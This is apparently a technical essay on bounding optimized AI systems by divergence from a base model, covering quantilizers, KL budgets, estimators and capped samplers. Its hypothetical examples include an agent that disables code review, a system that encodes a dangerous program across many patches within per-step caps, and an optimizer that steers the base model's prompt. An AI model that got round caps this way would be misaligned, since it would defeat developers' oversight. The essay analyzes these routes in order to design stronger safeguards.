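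Classical theory bounds the error in a training algorithm's estimate of how much an update will improve the model, but the bound grows with the square of the sequence length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a 4,096-token answer with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677, although the highest possible reward is 1. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole answer is at most 0.41 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the average reward can change by at most 0.45. The paper derives tighter bounds on the error, and its method excludes entire answers from training if they violate the divergence limit.

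Other methods keep limits on individual tokens but account for length differently. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one bound from the largest divergence at any token and another from the average, which is tighter for long answers. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change to an early token matters more because it affects everything written afterwards. Its method weights the limit by token position and adds a cumulative budget for the text so far.

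Caps also compound across updates, so a hundred updates that each raise an output's probability by at most 10% can together raise it nearly 14,000-fold.

### Independent decisions

Per-step budgets are enough when decisions are truly independent. This requires that earlier decisions don't affect the situations in which later ones arise, and that total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision. If each of T decisions has a cap of k and a base harm rate of p, then

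expected number of harms ≤ T · k · p

The probability of at least one harm has the same limit. In the patch system, a cap of 1,000 allows up to a 0.1% chance of harm per patch, so on average there could be 0.1 harmful patches in 100, or one in 1,000.

A limit on harm per patch may therefore be too loose for a long deployment. Suppose developers want at most a 0.1% chance of any harm in 100 patches, with the cap of 900 that the task needs. The base harm rate must then be below one in 90 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 270 million harmless draws, a hundred times as many as for a single patch.

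A budget for the whole series would be safer but would leave the system almost useless. If the base solves each of 100 independent tasks once in a thousand tries, a system with a total budget of 10 bits can solve fewer than three of them on average. Solving 90% of them takes at least 850 bits, because each task needs 8.5 bits of KL divergence and the divergences add.

### Repeated games

The formula for independent decisions fails if harm depends on a combination of decisions. This can happen in the repeated games in which MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly.

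A two-round game illustrates the problem. In each round, the system picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution picks uniformly at random. A quantilizer that keeps the top eighth in each round always picks two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only once in 64 games on average, so if all the harm comes from these pairs, the quantilizer's expected harm is 64 times the base distribution's. A quantilizer that instead ranks whole pairs and keeps the top eighth draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its expected harm is at most 8 times the base distribution's, but its average score per round is 0.83 rather than 0.94.

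The gap becomes enormous with more rounds. Suppose a system writes a million patches, each of which has two equally good forms, and the base picks either form half the time. Another program records the choices as zeros and ones, then runs the resulting file as code. The system could write any program this way, including a dangerous one, without ever making a choice more than twice as likely as the base does. The base would write that particular file with a probability of 2^−1,000,000, so the system could increase the expected harm by far more than the factor of two that would be the limit if harm were additive across patches.

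Separate quantilizers that judge each patch on its own would write such a file only by chance. The danger comes from a system that plans across patches while keeping each choice within its cap. Most real series of decisions probably have no such hidden link, so a budget for the whole series would usually be stricter than necessary. But a per-decision budget is a guarantee only if someone can rule out such links.

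### When early actions change later situations

Even if harm adds up step by step, an agent may create situations where the base itself is dangerous. Suppose a software project's automated review is either on or off. The base turns review off once in 1,000 steps, for example to find a fault. While review is off, the base has a 10% chance of turning it back on at each step. In the long run, review is off about 1% of the time.

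Now suppose an optimized agent copies the base except that it never turns review back on. When review is off, the probability of leaving it off rises from 90% to 100%, a ratio of only 1.11, or 0.15 bits. In the long run, review is always off, which is about 101 times as often as under the base.

| | Base | Optimized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning review off, per step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of leaving it off, per step | 90% | 100% |
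| Long-run share of time with review off | 1% | 100% |
| Harm per step, if one in a million with review on and 1% with it off | 0.01% | 1% |

Developers who measured the base only while review was on would estimate p at one in a million. The agent's actual harm rate is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher, although it writes patches exactly as the base does. Multiplying the base's correct long-run average of 0.01% by the cap of 1.11 still gives a figure about 90 times lower than the agent's actual rate.

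A budget for the whole trajectory does limit this change, because the agent uses another 0.15 bits at every step while review is off. A budget of 10 bits lasts about 66 such steps. A budget on states also limits it. If no state can become more than twice as common as under the base, review is off at most 2% of the time, and harm from the patches at most doubles.

Prinster and colleagues' calibration method assumes that the mix of situations stays stable. That assumption is reasonable for medical questions from separate users, but not for an agent whose actions create the situations it faces later, such as the agent with the review switch.

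Limits on actions can also be too strict. If the base picks evenly among 1,024 equivalent ways of wording a message and the agent always uses the same one, each message adds 10 bits of divergence, even though the choice of wording may not affect later events. A limit on states leaves out such differences, but it also leaves out harmful actions that don't change the recorded state, such as sending a password to a stranger. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy measures include these actions because they count states and actions together.

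Limits on how often states and actions occur don't cover harm that depends on their order. In the million-patch example, the dangerous file might contain about as many zeros as ones, so the frequencies could look normal. The difference would show only if the state included the file's contents. If the state has to include the entire history, a limit on states becomes a limit on trajectories.

### Quantilizing over policies

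Everitt and colleagues' earlier bound assumed that an agent can stay in any state. In most tasks the agent has to keep moving, so they also considered quantilizing over whole policies. Simply picking at random among policies with high observed reward gives little protection. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of those policies may get their reward from it.

The solution is to choose candidate policies that get reward from different states. The agent first estimates the long-run reward of every policy whose actions depend only on the current state. It then chooses a collection of policies whose sets of supporting states don't overlap. Each state in a set of m must contribute at least δ/m to its policy's average reward, so each policy earns at least δ. Finally, the agent picks one of the supporting states at random and follows that state's policy. A policy with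 more supporting states is more likely to be chosen, which is useful because it depends less on any one of them.

If there are n supporting states in total and at most c corrupt states, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

1 − δ(1 − c/n)

With 100 supporting states, one of them corrupt, and δ at 0.8, the limit is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewarding states may need a much lower δ. With δ at 0.2, the limit is 0.80, which guarantees very little. The theorem also requires that every policy's long-run behavior not depend on where it starts, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes whose occurrence depends on the starting point. Everitt and colleagues describe the method as unsuitable for practical use because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

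The experiments tested the simpler agent, which picks a state and stays there. In a world of 25 tiles, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The world also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and the threshold is the lowest observed reward that the quantilizer accepts.

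| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Quantilizing helped most when there were several good tiles. The threshold of 0.8 recommended by the theory did badly with a single goal tile, but all three worlds have fewer rewarding tiles than the theory assumes. Results also varied greatly between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

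### Quantilal control

*Quantilal control* applies a cap to the states an agent visits. It assumes a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward R and an unknown penalty C. The penalty is known only to be nonnegative and to average at most 1 under a reference policy. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of R − ηC, where η sets the penalty's weight.

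Let Z_P(s) and Z_Q(s) be the shares of time that the agent's policy and the reference policy spend in state s, again with less weight on later steps. The worst penalty puts all its weight on the state whose share has grown the most. Its value there can be as high as 1/Z_Q(s), so the agent's expected penalty is Z_P(s)/Z_Q(s). The agent therefore maximizes

average reward − η · max [Z_P(s)/Z_Q(s)]

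The subtracted term is η times the largest ratio, not its logarithm. If we ignore the discount on later steps, turning review off permanently in the two-state example is worthwhile only if it raises the reward per step by more than about 100η. The same change would barely increase a penalty based on the agent's actions.

Some optimal quantilal policy always depends only on the current state and the step number, which makes it a *Markov policy*. If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor, some optimal policy is also *stationary*, meaning it depends on the state alone. Ordinary reward maximization has the same two properties. Unlike a maximizer, though, a quantilal policy may have to choose its actions at random to keep the largest ratio down.

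Limits on occupancy are harder to handle than separate limits at each step, because what the agent does in one state affects how often it visits the others. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, note that separate KL limits for each state and action let a problem be solved one step at a time, though their limits apply to uncertainty about the environment rather than to the agent's policy. Quantilal control instead uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. With constantly shrinking weights, it finds the best guaranteed value and a suitable stationary policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

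But that description lists every state, and a software project has far too many to list. The method also requires the transition probabilities, the rewards and how often the reference policy visits each state. Its guarantee covers only penalties that add up over states, so it doesn't rule out the file written one patch at a time unless the state records the file. Quantilal control shows that planning over many steps doesn't make quantilization fundamentally harder than maximization, but it doesn't give a method for an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

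### How fast does a budget run out?

Over many steps, an agent's divergence from the base distribution may grow at a steady rate or come from a few decisive steps. An agent that diverges by 0.001 nats per token accumulates about 1,440 bits over a million tokens. If it differs from the base only in 20 choices of half a bit each, it accumulates 10 bits, however long it runs.

Researchers could find out which is more typical by running the same agent on tasks of increasing length and plotting total divergence against the number of steps. A straight line would mean no fixed budget is enough for open-ended work. A curve that levels off would make whole-trajectory budgets more practical, but researchers would then have to check what the early steps had changed.

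Researchers could test whether the agent has moved into situations where the original estimate of p is too low by stopping it at different points and letting the base take over. If the base does more harm after a late takeover than after an early one, the estimate is too low for the later situations. These tests would have to run in an isolated environment, and rare harms would require very many takeovers. Researchers could also trace each harmful result back to the actions that caused it. If most harms each came from a single action, adding up per-step limits would be reasonable as long as the situations stayed ordinary. Harms that needed several actions together would require a budget covering all of those actions.

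## Can the divergence be measured or certified?

A budget is useful only if developers can check that a system stays within it, or build the system so that it cannot exceed it. Checking is easiest when P and Q are both language models whose token probabilities the developers can read, and much harder when they have only samples.

### Two models with readable probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Developers can therefore estimate the KL divergence by drawing answers from P, calculating ln [P(x)/Q(x)] for each one and averaging the results. They can't calculate it exactly because it is a sum over every possible text.

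Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this estimator, called k1, with two others. For an answer x from P, let r = Q(x)/P(x). Then

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first estimator is right on average, but when P and Q are close, it is mostly noise and about half its values are negative. The second is never negative, but it is biased. The third adds r − 1 to the first. This term averages zero under P and tends to be low when the first estimator is high, so it can cancel much of the noise without adding bias.

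The table gives the bias and standard deviation of single-sample estimates, as multiples of the true KL divergence, when P and Q are normal distributions of equal width. The first two cases are Schulman's, and the third applies the same formulas at 10 bits.

| Estimator | Bias, KL 0.005 nats | Std. dev., KL 0.005 nats | Bias, KL 0.5 nats | Std. dev., KL 0.5 nats | Bias, KL 6.93 nats | Std. dev., KL 6.93 nats |
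|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 148 |

At 10 bits, k3 is by far the noisiest estimator, although it looks like the best choice in Schulman's cases. Its standard deviation is about 1,024 nats, because r is enormous for answers that Q gives often and P hardly ever gives. With k1, 10,000 answers are enough to estimate the divergence with a standard error of about 0.04 nats.

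Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. With one answer for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. k3 gave an average of 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, and they attribute the lower average to numerical instability. The problem came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the tuned model almost never wrote.

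Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses *Rao–Blackwellization*, a standard way to reduce noise by replacing part of a random sample with its exact average. At each position in a sampled answer, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, instead of the log ratio for the one token sampled from P. The estimate for that answer is the sum of these divergences. The only remaining noise comes from which texts are sampled from P. They prove that this estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needed about half as many answers as k1 for the same precision. The estimator adds little computation because the models produce the full lists of probabilities anyway.

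The sampling method also affects the divergence. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities. Suppose the base uses top-p sampling and the optimized model doesn't. The base gives zero probability to any answer with a token it drops, so the ratio for that answer is infinite, and so is the KL divergence, even if the two models have identical weights. If only the optimized model uses top-p, with p = 0.95, each token can become up to 1/0.95 times as likely, which could add as much as 74 bits over 1,000 tokens.

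Developers therefore have to calculate probabilities for the distribution that the system samples from. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a training library, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution that supplies their log-probabilities. Otherwise k3 estimates neither D_KL(P‖Q) nor D_KL(Q‖P). Even with matching probabilities, k3 is biased if P can never produce something that Q can. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the base into the optimized policy so that each can produce whatever the other can. With a 1% share, Q/P can't exceed 100, which also makes k3 more stable. But the mixture doesn't limit P/Q, the ratio that matters for harm.

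Developers can learn little about rare outputs from even an accurate KL estimate. The model described earlier returned one special string once in a million outputs. Developers could calculate that string's ratio exactly, but they would first have to find the string.

### When nobody can calculate an answer's probability

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to it:

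P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning, answer)

Nobody can compute this sum, but it is easy to calculate the probability of one particular transcript, with its reasoning and answer together. Dropping the reasoning is a form of processing, which can't increase a divergence of any order (the *data-processing inequality*). The divergence over whole transcripts is therefore an upper limit on the divergence over answers:

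D_α(P‖Q over answers) ≤ D_α(P‖Q over transcripts)

If a cap ensures that no transcript is more than k times as likely under P as under Q, then no answer is more than k times as likely either, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the transcripts that end in it.

The divergence between transcripts can be a very loose upper limit on the divergence between answers. Suppose a model's reasoning runs to 5,000 tokens and diverges from the base by 0.01 nats per token. The transcripts then diverge by 50 nats, or 72 bits. If the answer is yes or no, and the optimized model says yes 99% of the time instead of 50%, the answers diverge by only 0.92 bits. Developers can measure the divergence for such short, common answers by counting how often each one occurs, but they need the limit from the transcripts for rare answers.

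The same method works for agents that use tools. A web server's replies may be impossible to model, but as the previous section showed, the environment's factors cancel if both policies face the same environment. Developers can run only the optimized agent, record its actions, and compute the probability that the base model assigns to each action given the same history. Summing the log ratios of the optimized model's probabilities to the base model's within each transcript, then averaging across transcripts, gives an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence over transcripts. The cancellation fails if the two agents face different environments, for example if only the optimized one has access to a payment system.

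Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, need a slightly different calculation. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At step t, a typical model calculates a mean μ from the current image and draws the next image from a normal distribution around that mean, with a fixed standard deviation σₜ. The probability of the final image is an integral over every path that leads to it, but each step is simple, because the KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σₜ². If both models start from the same noise, the chain rule and the data-processing inequality give

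D_KL(P‖Q over images) ≤ Σ E_P[‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / (2σₜ²)]

If the means differ by half a standard deviation at each of 50 steps, every step adds 0.125 nats, and the images diverge by at most 6.25 nats, or 9 bits. Some samplers add no noise after the start, so σₜ is zero and the formula gives no limit if the means differ at all.

This calculation can bound the Rényi divergence. If the means never differ by more than half a standard deviation, whatever the current image, the order-2 divergence is at most 12.5 nats, or 18 bits. The calculation doesn't cap the probability ratio, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means has no upper limit.

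Divergence is hardest to measure or certify when the model is closed. If a company sells access to a model but returns only text, outsiders can't see the token probabilities or the hidden reasoning, so they have to work from sampled answers.

### What samples alone can show

The usual way to estimate a KL divergence from samples rearranges the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any bounded function f of the output,

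D_KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f]

Both averages can be estimated from samples. A *variational* estimator trains a neural network to find the f that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The result is a lower bound on the divergence, which can show that a system has exceeded its budget. Safety requires an upper bound, because only that can show that the system has stayed within its budget.

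*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can use N samples of Q to guarantee a lower bound on the divergence greater than ln N, even if P is known exactly. With a million samples, the guaranteed lower bound can be at most 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits.

The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. No output is more than N times as likely under P as under this mixture, so P's KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws from the mixture include none from P, and the sample then looks just like one from Q. A method that often reported more than ln N for Q would therefore sometimes do so for the mixture, where it would be wrong. If a method is right at least 99% of the time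 for every distribution, it can report more than ln N at most 4% of the time.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular variational estimator needs relatively few samples. The proof overlooked that the average of e^f can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the ln N limit for the case where samples are available from both distributions, as with a closed model.

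Without further assumptions, samples can't give an upper bound on the divergence. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) proves that the worst-case error of any estimator is infinite, even with only two possible outcomes. Suppose P picks A or B with equal probability. One base produces A with probability one in a billion, and another with probability 2^−1000. A million draws from either base will almost certainly all be B, but the KL divergence of P is 14 bits from the first base and 499 bits from the second.

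Estimation becomes possible if one assumes that no ratio exceeds a known cap f. Bu and colleagues show that, with k possible outputs, the number of draws from Q must then be much larger than kf/ln k. For a million possible outputs and a cap of 1,024, kf/ln k is about 74 million. There are vastly more than a million possible patches, and the method assumes the cap that a safety case would need to establish.

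The following table shows how little a large test can reveal about one rare kind of output:

| Probability under Q | Probability under P | Ratio | Chance that a million draws from each contain no such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | one in a billion | 1 | 99.8% |
| one in a billion | one in a million | 1,000 | 37% |
| 10^−15 | one in 10 million | 100 million | 90% |
| 10^−30 | one in a billion | 10^21 | 99.9% |

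The first and last rows would produce the same clean test, although the ratios are 1 and 10^21.

If a test of P finds no harm, the earlier 3/N rule bounds the harm rate, but only for harms that reviewers can recognize. A certified cap would also cover harms that nobody can identify.

### How far old data can stretch

Developers who can calculate the ratios may hope to avoid running the optimized system and instead reweight outputs from the base. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many outputs this takes. When the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, the number is about

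N ≈ e^D_KL(P‖Q)

At a KL divergence of 10 bits, the estimate takes about 1,024 draws, and at 100 bits it takes about 10^30. With far fewer draws the estimate is unreliable, and with far more it is accurate for quantities that aren't too rare or extreme.

The traditional rule, based on the variance of the estimate, requires about 1 + χ² draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL rule never requires more than this and can require far fewer, because averaging the logarithm of the weights dampens the rare, large ones. But halving the main term in the error limit still takes 16 times as many draws.

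For rare harms, the required sample size depends on a different divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating a small probability to within a small percentage takes about e^D draws, where D is the KL divergence from Q of P's output distribution *conditional on harm*. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this into a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

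In the patch system, if optimization makes all harmful patches more likely by the same factor, D is ln(1/p), or ln 1,000,000. The estimate therefore takes on the order of a million draws, however small the overall divergence is. If the optimized system strongly favors one harmful patch that the base writes once in a billion draws, the estimate takes about a billion draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging accuracy by the variance of the sampled weights, because the variance can be low when the sample is too small to include any of the large weights. A better check is whether the weights average about 1, as they should under Q. But a sample can pass this check and still give a wrong harm estimate. If harmful patches make up 0.1% of P and the sample contains none, the average falls only from 1 to 0.999.

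### Enforcing the limit

Developers can avoid most of these problems by controlling how the system produces its outputs. For instance, if the system picks at random from the top m of N draws from the base model, no output can be more than N/m times as likely as it is under the base, even if the base is a closed model.

When developers can read the probabilities, they can instead filter a trained model with the rejection sampling of Prinster and colleagues. This method draws from P until it accepts an output, accepting each output x with probability min{1, βQ(x)/P(x)}. Its cap is β/Z, but the acceptance rate Z varies by prompt, so developers would have to estimate it for each one.

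Allowing only one attempt removes this problem. If the system rejects its first proposal, it returns a fresh draw from the base. The probability of returning x is then

min{P(x), βQ(x)} + (1 − Z) · Q(x) ≤ (β + 1) · Q(x)

With β = 1,023, the cap is 1,024 for every prompt, whatever Z is. With R attempts before the fallback, the cap is Rβ + 1. For a reasoning model, the filter can use the ratio of the whole transcript, and the cap then also covers the answer. An agent has to complete its draft in an isolated environment before the filter is applied, because rejecting a transcript doesn't undo any emails the agent has already sent.

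Another approach limits each token as the model writes it. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, developed a method of this kind to stop models from copying books. It combines a "risky" model, trained on mixed sources, with a "safe" one, trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the system chooses the next token from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

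new probability ∝ Q^w · P^(1−w)

Here Q is the safe model and P the risky one. At each step, the system uses the smallest weight w that keeps the KL divergence from Q within that step's budget. By the chain rule, the step budgets add up to a limit on the divergence for the whole text. Unused budget carries over to later steps. If the prompt looks like the opening of a book that the risky model has memorized, the system starts with a smaller budget, because most copying begins early in a text.

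He and colleagues combined a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with a risky one of 70 billion. At settings that eliminated at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky model and the safe one, the combined system scored up to 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. The combined system ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model.

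The guaranteed limits are much weaker than these results. He et al. tested budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token for texts of up to 200 tokens, which gives totals of 20 to 4,000 nats. A 20-nat total is a useful limit for a long passage. If the safe model would reproduce the passage with probability e^−500, the combined system can do so at most about 4% of the time. But 20 nats is 29 bits, and in the patch system a KL budget of 20 bits is enough to allow harm every time. He et al. also built a version that limits the max-divergence, which gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

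Bounding the scores can also limit divergence. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) studies systems that multiply each token's base probability by e^(score/β) and then rescale. If scores lie between 0 and B and the answer has at most T tokens, the KL divergence is at most TB/β. The max-divergence has the same bound, because the multiplier is at most e^(B/β) and rescaling can't increase it. For 200 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, keeping this bound within 10 bits requires a β of at least 29, which means no token's probability can rise more than about 3.5% above its base value.

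*Train What You Deploy* (2026), on training a coding model, adds up certified limits on the total variation distance at each token to get a limit for a whole response. It distinguishes this certificate from masking, the common practice of leaving some tokens out of a training update when the model has moved too far from an earlier version. Masking doesn't certify the result because it may keep an update that points back toward the earlier version even when the current distance is over the limit. A certificate in total variation would still be a poor safeguard against rare harm, as Cohen and colleagues showed.

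### What a built-in limit depends on

A guarantee by construction rests on assumptions about how the system samples and selects, rather than on statistical assumptions. For the top-m rule, each draw has to follow Q, the number of draws has to be fixed in advance, and the final choice has to be random. The cap on a single output holds even if the draws aren't independent, because the expected number of times x appears is still N · Q(x). Independence matters for a series of outputs. If a faulty random-number generator reuses the same draws for 100 tasks, one unlucky batch can cause harm in all of them.

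Small bugs can loosen the cap. Suppose the software restarts with a new batch after any crash, including one caused by testing a proposed patch. Batches without a particular kind of patch might crash more often, so restarting would favor batches that contain it. With up to ten restarts, the system effectively chooses from up to 11 batches, and the cap can be 11 times as high as intended.

Rejection sampling also depends on accurate probabilities. Different software can give slightly different probabilities for the same model and text. If the computed P/Q is too low by 0.001 nats per token, the error over 5,000 tokens is 5 nats, and a nominal cap of 1,024 becomes about 152,000. *Train What You Deploy* lets developers reserve more of the budget for positions where they expect larger numerical errors, provided they set this allocation before certifying a response.

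The cap also covers only the outputs that pass through the sampler. If the system can run code while drafting, or save rejected drafts where another program will read them, it can affect the world without having an output selected. An optimized model can also influence the outputs by writing the prompt for the base model. Each draw then follows Q for that prompt, but nothing limits how the optimized model chose the prompt, so the cap is relative to a base distribution that the optimizer helped to pick. Consensus sampling, which compares several models, has the same weakness if one of the models can write the prompt for the others.

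### Privacy audits

Engineers who work on differential privacy have faced this problem for years, because its standard form, *pure* differential privacy, is a cap on probability ratios. An auditor who can't see inside the system runs it many times on two databases that differ by one record and looks for a set of outputs S that breaks the limit:

P(S) > e^ε · Q(S) + δ

Here e^ε is the claimed cap and δ is a small allowed excess, which is zero for pure differential privacy. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls such a set a counterexample. Finding one disproves the claim, but the claim could still be false even if millions of runs turn up none.

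*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of runs can verify pure differential privacy from outputs alone. Many of its arguments carry over to Rényi versions. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate privacy levels without assumptions.

A full description of the system helps, even if the auditor doesn't trust it. The auditor then needs at least on the order of 1/(βα²) runs, where β is here the probability of the least likely output and α is the error in ε that the auditor will tolerate. If the least likely output has a probability of one in a billion and the tolerance is 0.1 nats, that is about 100 billion runs.

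Auditors can verify the weaker version, with a positive δ, in finitely many runs. This version limits the E_M-divergence, which is the excess over a cap. If auditors have no description of the system, the number of runs they need grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. That is feasible for a survey with a few hundred possible results, but not for a system that writes software.

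Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a given number of runs is enough to verify a guarantee, the same number is enough to tell two databases apart under any system that clearly violates it. A guarantee that outsiders can check with few runs is therefore weak. They conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee or the owner must reveal more about the system.

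In practice, privacy guarantees come from a proof about the algorithm, and auditors check the implementation for bugs. Developers could do the same for a capped sampler. They could pick a harmless feature that the base produces once in 100,000 outputs, such as an unusual variable name, and temporarily give outputs with that feature the highest scores. With a cap of 1,024, the feature should appear about 102 times or fewer in 10,000 runs. If it appeared 300 times, the sampler would be broken. A count of 90 would be consistent with a working cap, but it would not rule out a bug that affects only other outputs.
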